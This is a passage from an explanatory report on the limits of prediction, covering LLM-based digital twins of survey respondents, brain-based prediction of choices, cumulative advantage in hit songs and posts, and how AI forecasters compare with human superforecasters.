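If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and their digital twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The twins' published accuracy of 71.7% is 87.7% of the people's own consistency, which implies a consistency of 71.7 / 0.877, or about 82%. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) reports a measured consistency of 81.72%.

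A model could predict people's answers better than their own past answers do, so the 82% test-retest consistency is a useful benchmark rather than a hard limit. Suppose someone answers "yes" to a question nine times out of ten, at random. If a survey asks them twice, they give the same answer with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. A predictor that knew they leaned towards "yes" would always guess "yes" and be right 90% of the time. A twin that scores 88% of test-retest consistency may therefore be further from the true ceiling than it looks.

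The ratio also doesn't account for how often guessing would be right. Deng and colleagues used the part of Twin-2K-500 that asks whether people would buy 40 products at given prices. People gave the same answer in a later survey wave 85% of the time. A twin with the full survey was right 57.3% of the time in one wave and 55.8% in the other, or about two-thirds of that benchmark, but random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Measured from that 50%, as in Fudenberg and colleagues' completeness measure, the twin covered only about a fifth of the distance to 85%.

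Deng and colleagues then used a program to search for the most useful answers. It selected the answers to seven questions about restraint in spending and dislike of commonplace brands. Given only those answers instead of the whole transcript, the same model was right about 62% of the time, a little over a third of the distance. Larger models with the whole transcript didn't significantly beat that. The test covered only 30 people and 20 products. Still, it suggests that much of the missing accuracy was learning error, because the transcript already contained the useful answers and the model had failed to pick them out.

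### Why a twin can be accurate and know little about the person

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The researchers compared the participants' digital twins with versions of the same model that had less information about each participant, or none.

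| What the predictor knew about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing (language model alone) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers score 0.629 because near misses get partial credit. The language model scores 0.734 using only its general knowledge of how people respond. Adding demographic facts about the individual raises the score to 0.746. Adding everything else the researchers knew about the person raises it to 0.748, but that last increase is well within the noise.

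A model can have high accuracy without being able to tell people apart. Suppose half the people answer 4 to a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and the other half answer 6. A model that gives 5 for everybody is off by one point out of a possible six each time, so its accuracy is 0.83, but its answers don't distinguish one half from the other. The correlation across people measures whether the twins of high scorers score higher than the twins of low scorers. The full survey did improve this correlation, from 0.145 to 0.197, but 0.197 corresponds to an R-squared of only about 0.04. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

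Wang and colleagues point out that if simulated answers matched the human ones perfectly as a group but were assigned to the wrong people, every average and experimental effect would stay the same, yet the answers would give no information about any individual. This matters when interpreting *From Five Dimensions to Many*, in which Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the Big Five answers of 816 people and had the models fill in nine other psychological scales. The correlations between the scales matched the human pattern with an R-squared above 0.88. The models had learned how traits go together in people generally, but they could still have guessed poorly about each of the 816.

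Correlations can also mislead, depending on what they compare. Peng and colleagues point out that Park's team, who reported much higher figures, calculated correlations across questions for each person. Almost anyone agrees more with "children should be safe" than with "taxes should double", so a model that reproduces this shared pattern will correlate well with everybody. Park's accuracy figures are harder to dismiss, since predictions based on interviews were nine points more accurate than those based on demographic facts. But the interview transcripts aren't public, so others can't check how closely they overlapped with the test questions, and the model's training data may have included well-known survey items.

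Twins do better in some settings. Kinzinger and Hartmann built them for 500 people from a German household survey that asks each person more than 900 questions, and tested them on 183 held-out questions from the same survey. The best combination reached an accuracy of 78.8%, and the best correlation was 0.59, three times the figure in the table. The questions probably explain much of the difference, because a person's answers about work, health and family are useful for predicting their other answers in the same survey, and much less useful for predicting their responses in a new experiment on luxury goods or misinformation.

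Digital twins also tend to make more rational choices than the people they model. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested six language models on Twin-2K-500 and found accuracies between 67.8% and 72.0%, with most correlations on single questions below 0.30. In one task, people repeatedly guessed which of two outcomes would occur, and the best strategy was to choose the likelier one every time. Every model did so, compared with 30% of people. Another experiment gave people a misleading number before asking how many African countries there are, to test whether it would pull their guesses towards it. Most of the models gave the correct answer, 54. DeepSeek V4-Flash, one of the newest models, reproduced 11 of the 16 known biases and effects, while the others reproduced five to seven, so this weakness may be shrinking.

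Digital twins built from people's ordinary writing have had the least success. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four language models people's Facebook posts and asked them to fill in a 60-question personality test as each author would. The answers weren't consistently better with the posts than without them, and longer extracts didn't reliably help. The models did best on people with scores near the middle of each trait, where guessing the average is nearly right anyway, and often misjudged people with very high or very low scores. All four were older models, including GPT-4.

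Another approach trains models on people's behaviour instead of their biographies. Binz and colleagues (2025) retrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on more than ten million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people it had not seen better than the original model did, and it also generalised to new tasks. Centaur is mainly a good model of how people in general behave in experiments. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann's summary, a follow-up by the same group found that training a language model to be a chat assistant makes it less like humans in such tasks, and that instructing an ordinary assistant to play a given persona did not improve its predictions of individuals.

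### Would a complete record of the brain raise the ceiling?

On the Twin-2K-500 measure, people's repeated answers fall 18 points short of perfect agreement with their earlier ones. Some of that gap presumably has causes that no survey records, such as a bad night's sleep or something a colleague said that morning. A complete record of a person's brain would contain the effects of these causes, which raises the question of how much better a predictor could do with one.

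The best-known evidence comes from *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008). Fourteen volunteers in a brain scanner pressed a left or right button whenever they felt like it, then reported which letter in a stream on a screen was showing when they made up their minds. Patterns of activity near the front of the brain predicted their choice up to seven seconds before the reported decision, or about ten seconds allowing for the scanner's delay.

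The brain scans predicted which of two buttons a volunteer would press with about 60% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Lages and Jaworska (2012), in *How Predictable are "Spontaneous Decisions" and "Hidden Intentions"?*, made the most damaging objection. People are bad at choosing randomly, and a program that knew only a volunteer's previous button presses could predict the next one about as well as the scans did. The brain signal may therefore have reflected a habit or a trace of the last choice rather than a decision already under way. Choosing between two meaningless buttons is also a poor model for choosing a job or a candidate, where people have reasons that an observer can learn about without a scanner.

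Finer measurements allow more accurate predictions, but over shorter periods. In *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex Predicts Volition*, Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011) recorded from electrodes implanted in the brains of 12 epilepsy patients. Using the activity of 256 neurons, they predicted a patient's decision to move a finger with over 80% accuracy, 700 milliseconds before the patient reported making it. The study doesn't show whether a complete record of neural activity could do the same hours or days ahead.

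Small disturbances in the brain seem to grow, which is a reason to doubt that one person can be modelled closely. London, Roth and colleagues (2010) estimated in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex* that one extra electrical pulse in one neuron of a rat's brain causes about 28 extra pulses among the neurons it connects to. If each of those has a similar effect, two brains that differ by a single pulse will soon have quite different patterns of firing. A predictor would then need to measure billions of cells almost perfectly, because even a tiny error would spoil a detailed forecast.

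A forecast of behaviour may not need the exact timing of each neuron's pulses. London and colleagues concluded that the cortex probably relies on average firing rates, since exact timing is too noisy to carry much information. Averages over many neurons can stay stable while individual pulses vary wildly, and people mostly give the same answers when asked again weeks later. Noise of this kind should matter most when the options are nearly balanced, so it could sway somebody torn between soup and salad but not a lifelong teetotaller offered a whisky.

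In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks whether some choices might be unpredictable even in principle. Physics forbids making a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state, and measuring such a state generally disturbs it. If quantum details inside neurons, for instance in the channels that let charged particles through the cell membrane, are sometimes amplified until they affect what a person does, no machine could gather everything it needed for a perfect prediction without altering the person. Aaronson also suggests that some of these details might trace back to the beginning of the universe without having left a record anywhere else, in which case nobody could even work out reliable odds for the person's choices. He offers this as a possibility that future brain science could refute.

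The main objection is that a predictor may not need the quantum state. A coarser description, such as which neurons connect and how strongly, might be enough to give good odds on what a person will do. Ordinary quantum randomness would still make single outcomes uncertain, but its probabilities are well defined, so the odds would remain accurate. Only the unrecorded details from the early universe would make the odds unreliable, and there is no evidence that those details influence anyone's decisions.

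## Why is it so hard to say which songs, books or posts will succeed?

Even a perfect digital copy of every listener in a country would not be enough to predict whether a new song will be a hit, because people mostly hear songs that others have already chosen. Charts, bestseller lists, view counts and friends all direct attention to what is already popular. Through this process, which sociologists call cumulative advantage, a small early lead, perhaps due to luck, can grow into a large one.

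Hits sell many times more than the average song or book, which suggests that they are exceptional, yet the companies that sell them regularly fail to pick them out beforehand. Cumulative advantage could explain this.

### The Pólya urn

The Pólya urn, a model named after the mathematician George Pólya, starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The colours can stand for two equally good songs, and each draw for a listener who is more likely to pick the song that more people have already picked.

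The first ball is red with probability 1/2. The urn then holds two reds and a blue, so the second ball is red with probability 2/3, and the chance of two reds is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance of two blues is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. Zero, one and two reds are therefore equally likely, and the same holds for longer runs. Any particular order of k reds and n − k blues has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders. Multiplying the two gives

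P(k reds in n draws) = 1/(n + 1)

which doesn't depend on k. After 100 draws, every number of reds from 0 to 100 has the same chance, one in 101, whereas 100 tosses of a fair coin nearly always give between 35 and 65 heads. In the long run, the share of red balls is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

Red's share still settles in each run, because each new ball changes it less as the urn fills. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, the next one can change red's share by at most about a tenth of a percentage point. Someone who saw only one run, with red settling at 80%, might well conclude that people prefer red.

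Before the first draw, the best forecast of red's final share is one half, and its R-squared is 0 even if the forecaster knows everything about the urn. Each draw adds information. The final share has a variance of 1/12, and after n draws the average remaining variance is 1/(6(n + 2)), so the highest possible R-squared is n/(n + 2). That is 0.50 after two draws, 0.83 after ten and 0.96 after 50.

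### One market, eight histories

A song is released only once, so nobody can check whether it would have flopped with different luck at the start. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, avoided this problem by running the same market several times. On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 visitors, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs, rate them from one to five stars and download them for free. The bands were so obscure that neither a student radio DJ nor the recruiting site's music editor recognised any of them.

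The site randomly assigned a fifth of visitors to a version without download counts and a tenth to each of eight "worlds", where visitors could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, so each world, with about 700 people, was a separate run of the same market.

The researchers ran this design twice. The first experiment showed the songs in a grid in random order. The second listed them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore.

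Salganik and colleagues measured success by market share, a song's share of all downloads in its world. For inequality they used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song has the same share and approaches 1 when one song takes everything. Their measure of unpredictability was the average gap between a song's shares in two different worlds:

u = average of |share in world j − share in world k| over all pairs of worlds

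If a song had 5%, 3% and 1% of downloads in three worlds, the gaps would be 2, 2 and 4 points, and u, their average, would be about 2.7 points. The figure for the whole market is the average of u over all 48 songs. Two groups of listeners would differ a little by chance even without any influence between listeners, so the researchers needed a baseline. They randomly split the visitors who saw no download counts into two halves, measured the gap between the halves, and repeated this 1,000 times.

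In both experiments, all eight worlds were more unequal than the market without counts, and outcomes varied between worlds by more than the baseline. Inequality and variation between worlds were both higher in the second experiment. The comparison between experiments is less reliable than the others because recruitment had changed and the share of women had risen from 36% to 74%, although the researchers doubted that these changes mattered much.

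Better songs still did better on average in the eight worlds. Salganik and colleagues defined a song's quality as its market share among people who saw no download counts, so it measures the audience's taste, not artistic merit. The best songs seldom failed and the worst seldom became hits, but a song of middling quality could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. The best songs had the least predictable market shares, since a good song might become a modest success or a huge one.

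The counts seem to have influenced visitors by directing their attention. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the data and found that other people's choices affected which songs visitors tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. The median visitor listened to only one song, so the choice of which song to try mattered a good deal.

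Researchers disagree about how far these results apply to real markets. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger there, because advertising, reviews and friends also sway listeners. But each world was small. In the first experiment the average song had about 17 downloads per world, so a few early listeners could make a large difference. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared the rankings with the songs' quality. The correlation was higher in the later half in 15 of the 16 worlds. In the first experiment it rose from between 0.57 and 0.69 to between 0.73 and 0.81, about as high as in a sample of the same size from people who had seen no download counts.

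Van de Rijt does not dispute that market shares differed between worlds. The songs' ranking was becoming more predictable, but how successful each one would be remained hard to predict. A record company needs to know how successful a band will be when deciding how much to spend on it.

### Forecasting posts with perfect knowledge

Eight worlds are too few to measure the limit on prediction precisely. In their Twitter study, Martin and colleagues combined a large data set with a simulation that could repeat the same event as often as they liked. The data covered 852 million tweets posted by 51 million users in February 2015, all with links to popular English-language websites. The researchers tried to predict how many reposts each tweet would get, using only information available before it was posted. Fewer than 3% of the tweets got ten or more reposts.

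Martin and colleagues trained their models on the first three weeks of the month and tested them on the last. Facts about the content, such as its topic and website, were nearly useless for prediction. Even with a record of how the same link had done in the past, the R-squared stayed below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, brought it close to 0.2. Adding the average number of reposts of that user's earlier tweets raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for the tweets with complete information. That average alone did almost as well as all the other facts together.

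They took this as a sign that better data would not help much, but the argument is indirect. The features were crude, and a current language model could read the linked article and estimate how many people would want to pass it on. When a link has a past record, that record is probably a better guide than any reading of the article, and it added very little. A fresh news story has no such record, so a good reading of it might help more.

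The simulation tested the same question without any missing data. Martin and colleagues built an artificial network of seven million users, with a few very popular accounts and many obscure ones, as on Twitter. Each post had an appeal, which they defined as the number of further people that each person who shared it would, on average, get to share it. They then started the same post from the same user 1,000 times, and did this for 10,000 users and 800 levels of appeal, eight billion runs in all. Any difference between runs of the same post from the same user had to be luck, so the simulation could measure the ceiling directly:

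highest R² = 1 − (variance between identical runs) / (variance across all posts)

When every post had the same appeal, at a level that matched real Twitter, the highest R-squared was 0.93. When appeal varied by 15% from post to post, it fell to 0.60, even though the predictor still knew each post's exact appeal. This is probably because more appealing posts spread very widely only some of the time, and these few large cascades account for most of the variance. Error in the predictor's estimate of appeal also lowered the highest R-squared, in one case from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the error rose from 20% to 30%.

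These numbers depend on the simulated network, which is much simpler than Twitter, and on the measure, R-squared, which gives the most weight to errors on the largest cascades. The limit on prediction could be higher with another measure, or for an easier question such as which of two posts will do better.

### Before launch and after it

Cheng and colleagues had been more optimistic in *Can cascades be predicted?* (2014), which reported strong performance in predicting whether a cascade already under way would keep growing. Martin and colleagues point out that this is a different task from forecasting a post's success before anyone has seen it. They call using early results to make the prediction "peeking".

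The Pólya urn shows why seeing early results makes prediction so much easier. Nobody can predict the final share before the first draw, but after 50 draws most of the luck that decides it has already happened. The early results of a real song or post also give evidence of its quality, and a forecaster doesn't need to separate luck from quality, because early success from either tends to continue. Early results also help with prediction in Music Lab. In *Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market*, Ormerod and Glass (2009) devised a rule for spotting the eventual winner early, and reported that it worked well, though not perfectly, on similar data they had not used to devise it.

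Studies that predict how far posts will spread usually leave out the hardest cases. In *A Comparison of Methods for Cascade Prediction*, Guo and Shakarian (2016) considered only cascades that reached at least 50 people, and used the first 50 to predict the final size. This does not address which posts will reach 50 people, and very few do. Predicting the final size is still useful because it varies widely. Of the 14,607 Twitter hashtags in their data that reached 50 users, half reached at least 106 and a tenth reached at least 587.

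Early reposts, like a film's opening weekend, come too late to help anyone decide what to make. That decision requires a forecast based on features of the work itself, and content features contributed least to the predictions of Martin and colleagues' models.

### Can someone steer what nobody can forecast?

If early accidents decide what succeeds, someone who can cause those accidents might control an outcome they could not have predicted. In the urn, this is easy if they act early. Adding ten red balls before the first draw gives red a long-run majority in 2,047 runs out of 2,048. Adding the same ten balls after 1,000 draws, when the colours are level, raises red's share only from 50% to 50.5%.

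People have long tried to sway others by faking approval or demand. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* gives the examples of claques, hired by theatres to applaud, and shill bidders, who place fake bids to raise auction prices. Field experiments confirm that an early push has some effect. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes one by Muchnik and colleagues, who randomly gave more than 100,000 comments on a website an up-vote, a down-vote or neither. The up-vote attracted further up-votes, while the down-vote attracted both more down-votes and enough up-votes to cancel them out.

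In another experiment, van de Rijt and colleagues donated to new projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Projects that received four donations from the researchers later got about eight times as many donations from other people as projects that received none. They got only about twice as many as projects that received one, and that difference could have been chance. The researchers' donations didn't change how many projects reached their funding goal.

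Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tried something much more drastic in a new version of Music Lab with 12,207 participants. After the market had been running for a while, they turned the charts upside down in two worlds. The most popular song appeared at the bottom of the list with the lowest download count, the least popular appeared at the top with the highest, and so on for all 48. From then on the counts rose normally. For most songs, as Salganik and Watts found, the false popularity became partly real over time. For the market as a whole it did not. (A published forecast that a song will be a hit might likewise help to make it one.)

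The inversion swapped the download counts of 24 pairs of songs, and in 20 pairs this favoured the song that people liked less. According to van de Rijt's reanalysis, the better-liked song gained ground afterwards in all 20 pairs, and in most it got more downloads after the swap than its rival. The song that had been first moved to last place, on a page that visitors had to scroll down. In one world, later visitors downloaded it about as often as the song that had been last (75 to 74), and in the other, much more often (99 to 58). The experiment ended while the recovery was still going on.

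Van de Rijt's explanation is that people follow the crowd too weakly to keep a bad choice in the lead. For a less-liked option to stay ahead, newcomers have to choose it at least as often as earlier people did:

probability that the next person chooses A ≥ share of earlier people who chose A

In the urn, neither side has an advantage of its own, so nothing pulls the share back. Suppose instead that only 15% of people would choose A over B if left alone, but 95% of early choosers happened to pick A. If newcomers choose A at a rate halfway between their own taste and the crowd's choices, 55% of them pick it. That is below 95%, so A's lead shrinks, the next people see a weaker signal, and B eventually overtakes A.

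He tested this on 5,068 people, who chose between two options on seven questions about topics such as wallpaper, music and which film star should be president. Some saw no counts of other people's choices, and between 31% and 41% of them chose the less popular option, depending on the question. Others saw false starting counts that gave the less popular option about 93% of the choices. The first 100 people in this group chose it roughly half the time. Later participants preferred the more popular option, which had the majority on all seven questions by the end.

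Such a correction can take a long time. In the 15% example, if the early lead came from 100 fake choices, A would stay ahead until roughly 400 real people had chosen. A temporary lead might be enough for a publisher who wants a strong first week, or a campaign with an election on a fixed date. Van de Rijt accepts that people who can manipulate popularity figures may profit from temporary distortions, but he doubts that planting a false majority and waiting is enough to produce a lasting consensus.

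One change to the experiment did produce lasting errors. Van de Rijt showed some participants only the options that two randomly chosen earlier participants had picked. If both had picked the same one, the program recorded that choice automatically. Under this rule, the less popular option stayed in the lead on two of the seven questions, those about film stars and environmental policies. Participants could no longer correct the error, because most never saw the alternative. The rule was extreme, and only about 550 people took part under it, but the result suggests that controlling what people see steers a market more powerfully than faking popularity does. Real markets also limit what people see, but less strictly. Shops have limited shelves and news coverage favours people who are already famous, though a determined reader can usually still find an obscure book.

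## How far ahead can political, economic and social events be forecast?

Elections, wars and recessions result from many people's interactions, as hit songs do, but they are often easier to forecast because forecasters can start from the status quo. A government that has lasted six years will probably last another month, but the status quo is a much poorer guide over ten years. To measure how quickly accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead, researchers run tournaments in which people assign probabilities to many future events, and then compare the forecasts with the outcomes.

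### Scoring a probability

A single forecast of 70% can't be proved wrong, since the event may or may not happen either way. Researchers therefore average over many forecasts, usually with the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It counts an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared error of a forecaster's probabilities. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. Suppose a forecaster gives a president a 90% chance of re-election and a treaty a 30% chance of being signed by June, and both happen. The squared errors are 0.1², or 0.01, and 0.7², or 0.49, which average 0.25. Anyone who answers 50% to every question also scores 0.25, so the forecaster's larger error on the treaty cancels the advantage gained on the election.

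A good score requires both calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. They discriminate well if they give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

If 20 of 100 governments fall within a year, a forecaster who gives each one a 20% chance of falling is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between them, and has a Brier score (mean squared error) of 0.16. A second forecaster gives an 80% chance to 20 governments, of which 16 fall, and a 5% chance to the other 80, of which four fall. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.07. R-squared compares a forecaster's squared error with the error from always guessing the average, which here is 20%, so the second forecaster's R-squared is 1 − 0.07/0.16, or 0.56.

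### The predictability horizon

Weather forecasters know roughly how far ahead they can predict. Small errors in their measurements of today's atmosphere grow until the forecast is no better than the historical average for the date. This happens about 15 days out, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

If errors double at a steady rate, the horizon is

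horizon = doubling time × log₂(error that makes the forecast useless / error today)

If a forecast's error doubles every two days and starts at a hundredth of the size that would make the forecast useless, the forecast stays useful for about 6.6 doublings, or 13 days. Halving the starting error adds only two days, so in a system like this, much better information extends the horizon only a little.

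The comparison with weather is loose, because nobody has equations for a society comparable to those for the atmosphere, or has measured how fast errors in political forecasts double. But the horizon can be defined the same way, as the point at which a forecast stops beating a simple baseline, such as the historical average or the assumption that nothing will change. The horizon depends on what is being forecast. The number of 40-year-olds can be forecast decades ahead, because everyone who will be 40 in 20 years is already alive, but the direction of a share price is hard to forecast even for tomorrow.

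### Tetlock's experts and the superforecasters

Over about two decades, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. A typical question asked whether something, such as a country's growth rate or a party's hold on power, would stay the same, increase or decrease. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), his book on the study, reported that on average the experts did about as well as someone who gave the three outcomes equal chances, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Those who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one theory. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, added that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance as their forecasts approached five years ahead.

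The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers and others, gave more encouraging results. It competed in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency held from 2011 to 2015, with about 500 questions about events such as elections, treaties and military clashes. In the first year, the project named 58 of its roughly 2,800 volunteers "superforecasters". Their Brier score was 0.25, against 0.37 for the others, on an older scale that runs from 0 to 2 (0.125 and 0.185 on the scale used here). Some of that gap must have been luck, because the project chose the superforecasters for their scores. But Tetlock and Gardner report that only about 30% of superforecasters fell out of the top group from one year to the next, far fewer than luck alone would produce.

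Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times. Skill and effort, without secret information, extended the superforecasters' range fivefold, which means that much of the ordinary forecasters' error at 300 days was learning error. The result also suggests that the weather formula, in which improvements add little extra time, describes these questions poorly.

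Most of the tournament's questions concerned events more than a month and less than a year away, so the results provide little evidence about how well people can forecast five or ten years ahead. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy reviewed past long-range forecasting exercises and found that forecasters usually had unclear or weak incentives to be accurate, and that very few studies could show why some forecasts were better than others.

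*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. The researchers chose these topics because they change slowly.

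### Wars and revolutions

*A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), by Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, describes a model that distinguished countries heading for civil war or a collapse of their institutions from countries that stayed stable. The model used few variables, gave two years' warning and was over 80% accurate on data from 1955 to 2003. Goldstone and Bates belonged to the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group.

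As with births, accuracy alone is misleading here, because such crises are rare. Suppose a model is right about 80% of countries in both groups, and three of 160 countries fall into crisis in a given year. It will flag two or three of those, along with about 31 countries where nothing happens. Ward et al. (2013) ran into this problem when they tested a well-known model of civil war on conflicts it had not been fitted to. With a high threshold for raising an alarm, the model caught three of 33 outbreaks and raised 26 false alarms. With a much lower threshold it caught 21 outbreaks and raised 508 false alarms. (Some alarms may look false only because a government took the warning seriously.)

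The task force's model has also become less accurate. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, found that its accuracy varied a great deal over time. It was most accurate in 1995–2004, the period its makers had used to test it, and did relatively poorly afterwards. The Arab Uprisings explain only part of the decline. They broke out in autocracies, whereas the model treated divided, partly democratic countries as the most fragile. Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems in models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time. More data from earlier decades won't fix this, because revolutions had different causes then.

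The Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS), run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, forecasts violence up to 36 months ahead. It updates its forecasts every month and covers both whole countries and squares of land about 55 kilometres across. These forecasts do best where people are already fighting, because violence tends to persist. Forecasting which peaceful places will turn violent is much harder, but governments and aid agencies need that information most.

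### Growth, recessions and public attitudes

Economists can't forecast as far ahead as the confidence of their published forecasts suggests. In *How far can we forecast?*, Breitung and Knüppel (2021) compared professional forecasts of the main economic variables with always predicting the long-run average, and found that the professionals had little advantage beyond two to four quarters.

Recessions are even harder to forecast. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, studied 63 countries from 1992 to 2014, which had 153 recession years in total. In April of the year before, the average private forecast had predicted only five of them. Forecasters usually realised something was wrong as the recession year approached, but they underestimated its severity until the year was nearly over. Official bodies did no better. One possible reason is that forecasters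 are slow to revise their numbers after bad news, which would be a fault of the forecasters rather than a limit on forecasting. Forecasters also missed strong booms.

The best test of forecasts of public attitudes is *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann and colleagues, 2023). In spring 2020, 86 teams of social scientists forecast American trends, such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias, month by month for the next year. Six months later, 120 teams made forecasts with the new data. On average, the scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical rules, such as using the historical average or assuming no change, or than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they knew the subject, used simple models and relied on earlier data.

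The pandemic made 2020 an unusual test year, but that should have favoured forecasters who understood why attitudes change over those who extrapolated past trends. National averages of this kind also change little within a year, so a forecast of "no change" is very hard to beat. The result therefore shows that the experts were little more accurate than simple methods, though their forecasts may still have been close to the truth.

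### AI forecasters in 2026

Language models can read the news, look up how often similar events happened in the past and estimate the probability of an event. Testing them on past events is risky because the outcome may appear in their training data or search results. *ForecastBench* (2024) therefore uses only questions whose answers are not yet known, and in its first results superforecasters outperformed the best models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that by October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). Extrapolating the trend, it projects that the best models will match superforecasters in late 2026.

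AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters a little early. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems, the best of them from the company Cassi AI, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above them on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which often concern one-of-a-kind events. The institute noted that the superforecasters' answers date from 2024 and that it used a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems.

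Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts, but did little of either in 2024. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer. *Not So Fast* also argues that models may be copying market prices. ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price, and one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

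A forum post, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), supports the second complaint. Dominus checked the benchmark's 527 entrants in August and found none that clearly beat the market price, after allowing for the number of entrants tested. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. An unreviewed preprint, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), was more negative about the models and more positive about the superforecasters, who added far more information than the models in the one round for which their forecasts are public. That is thin evidence for the superforecasters' lead, though the finding about the models covers 25 rounds.

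The forecasting platform Metaculus has compared people and machines more directly. In each season its "Pros", forecasters with excellent records on the site, answer a set of the same new questions as the bots, which can't see the Pros' answers. The bot team consists of the ten bots that did best on other questions. The score for a yes-or-no question that resolves "yes" is

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

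A negative average means the bots gave what actually happened a lower probability than the Pros did. The last column of the table converts each average into an example in which the Pros gave the true outcome a 60% probability.

| Season | Bots' average score against Pros | Bots' probability where Pros gave 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
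| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the summer gap between the Pros and the bots, like the spring one, was far too small to distinguish from chance. In the spring, nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot, but in the summer only four did. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots were therefore compared with a live team, which answers Good Judgment's main objection, but the spring comparison rested on just 99 questions.

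In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, ahead of hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours on it, according to the Hindustan Times. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who has worked with one of the AI companies, compares such wins to results in exhibition matches, but he now thinks AI is close to human performance.

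### Do AI systems see further, or only as far as good humans?

All these contests cover periods well within the range over which good human forecasters already do well. The cup's questions resolve within four months, and the spring tournament's resolved between January and May. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement is still better for forecasts years ahead, but AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

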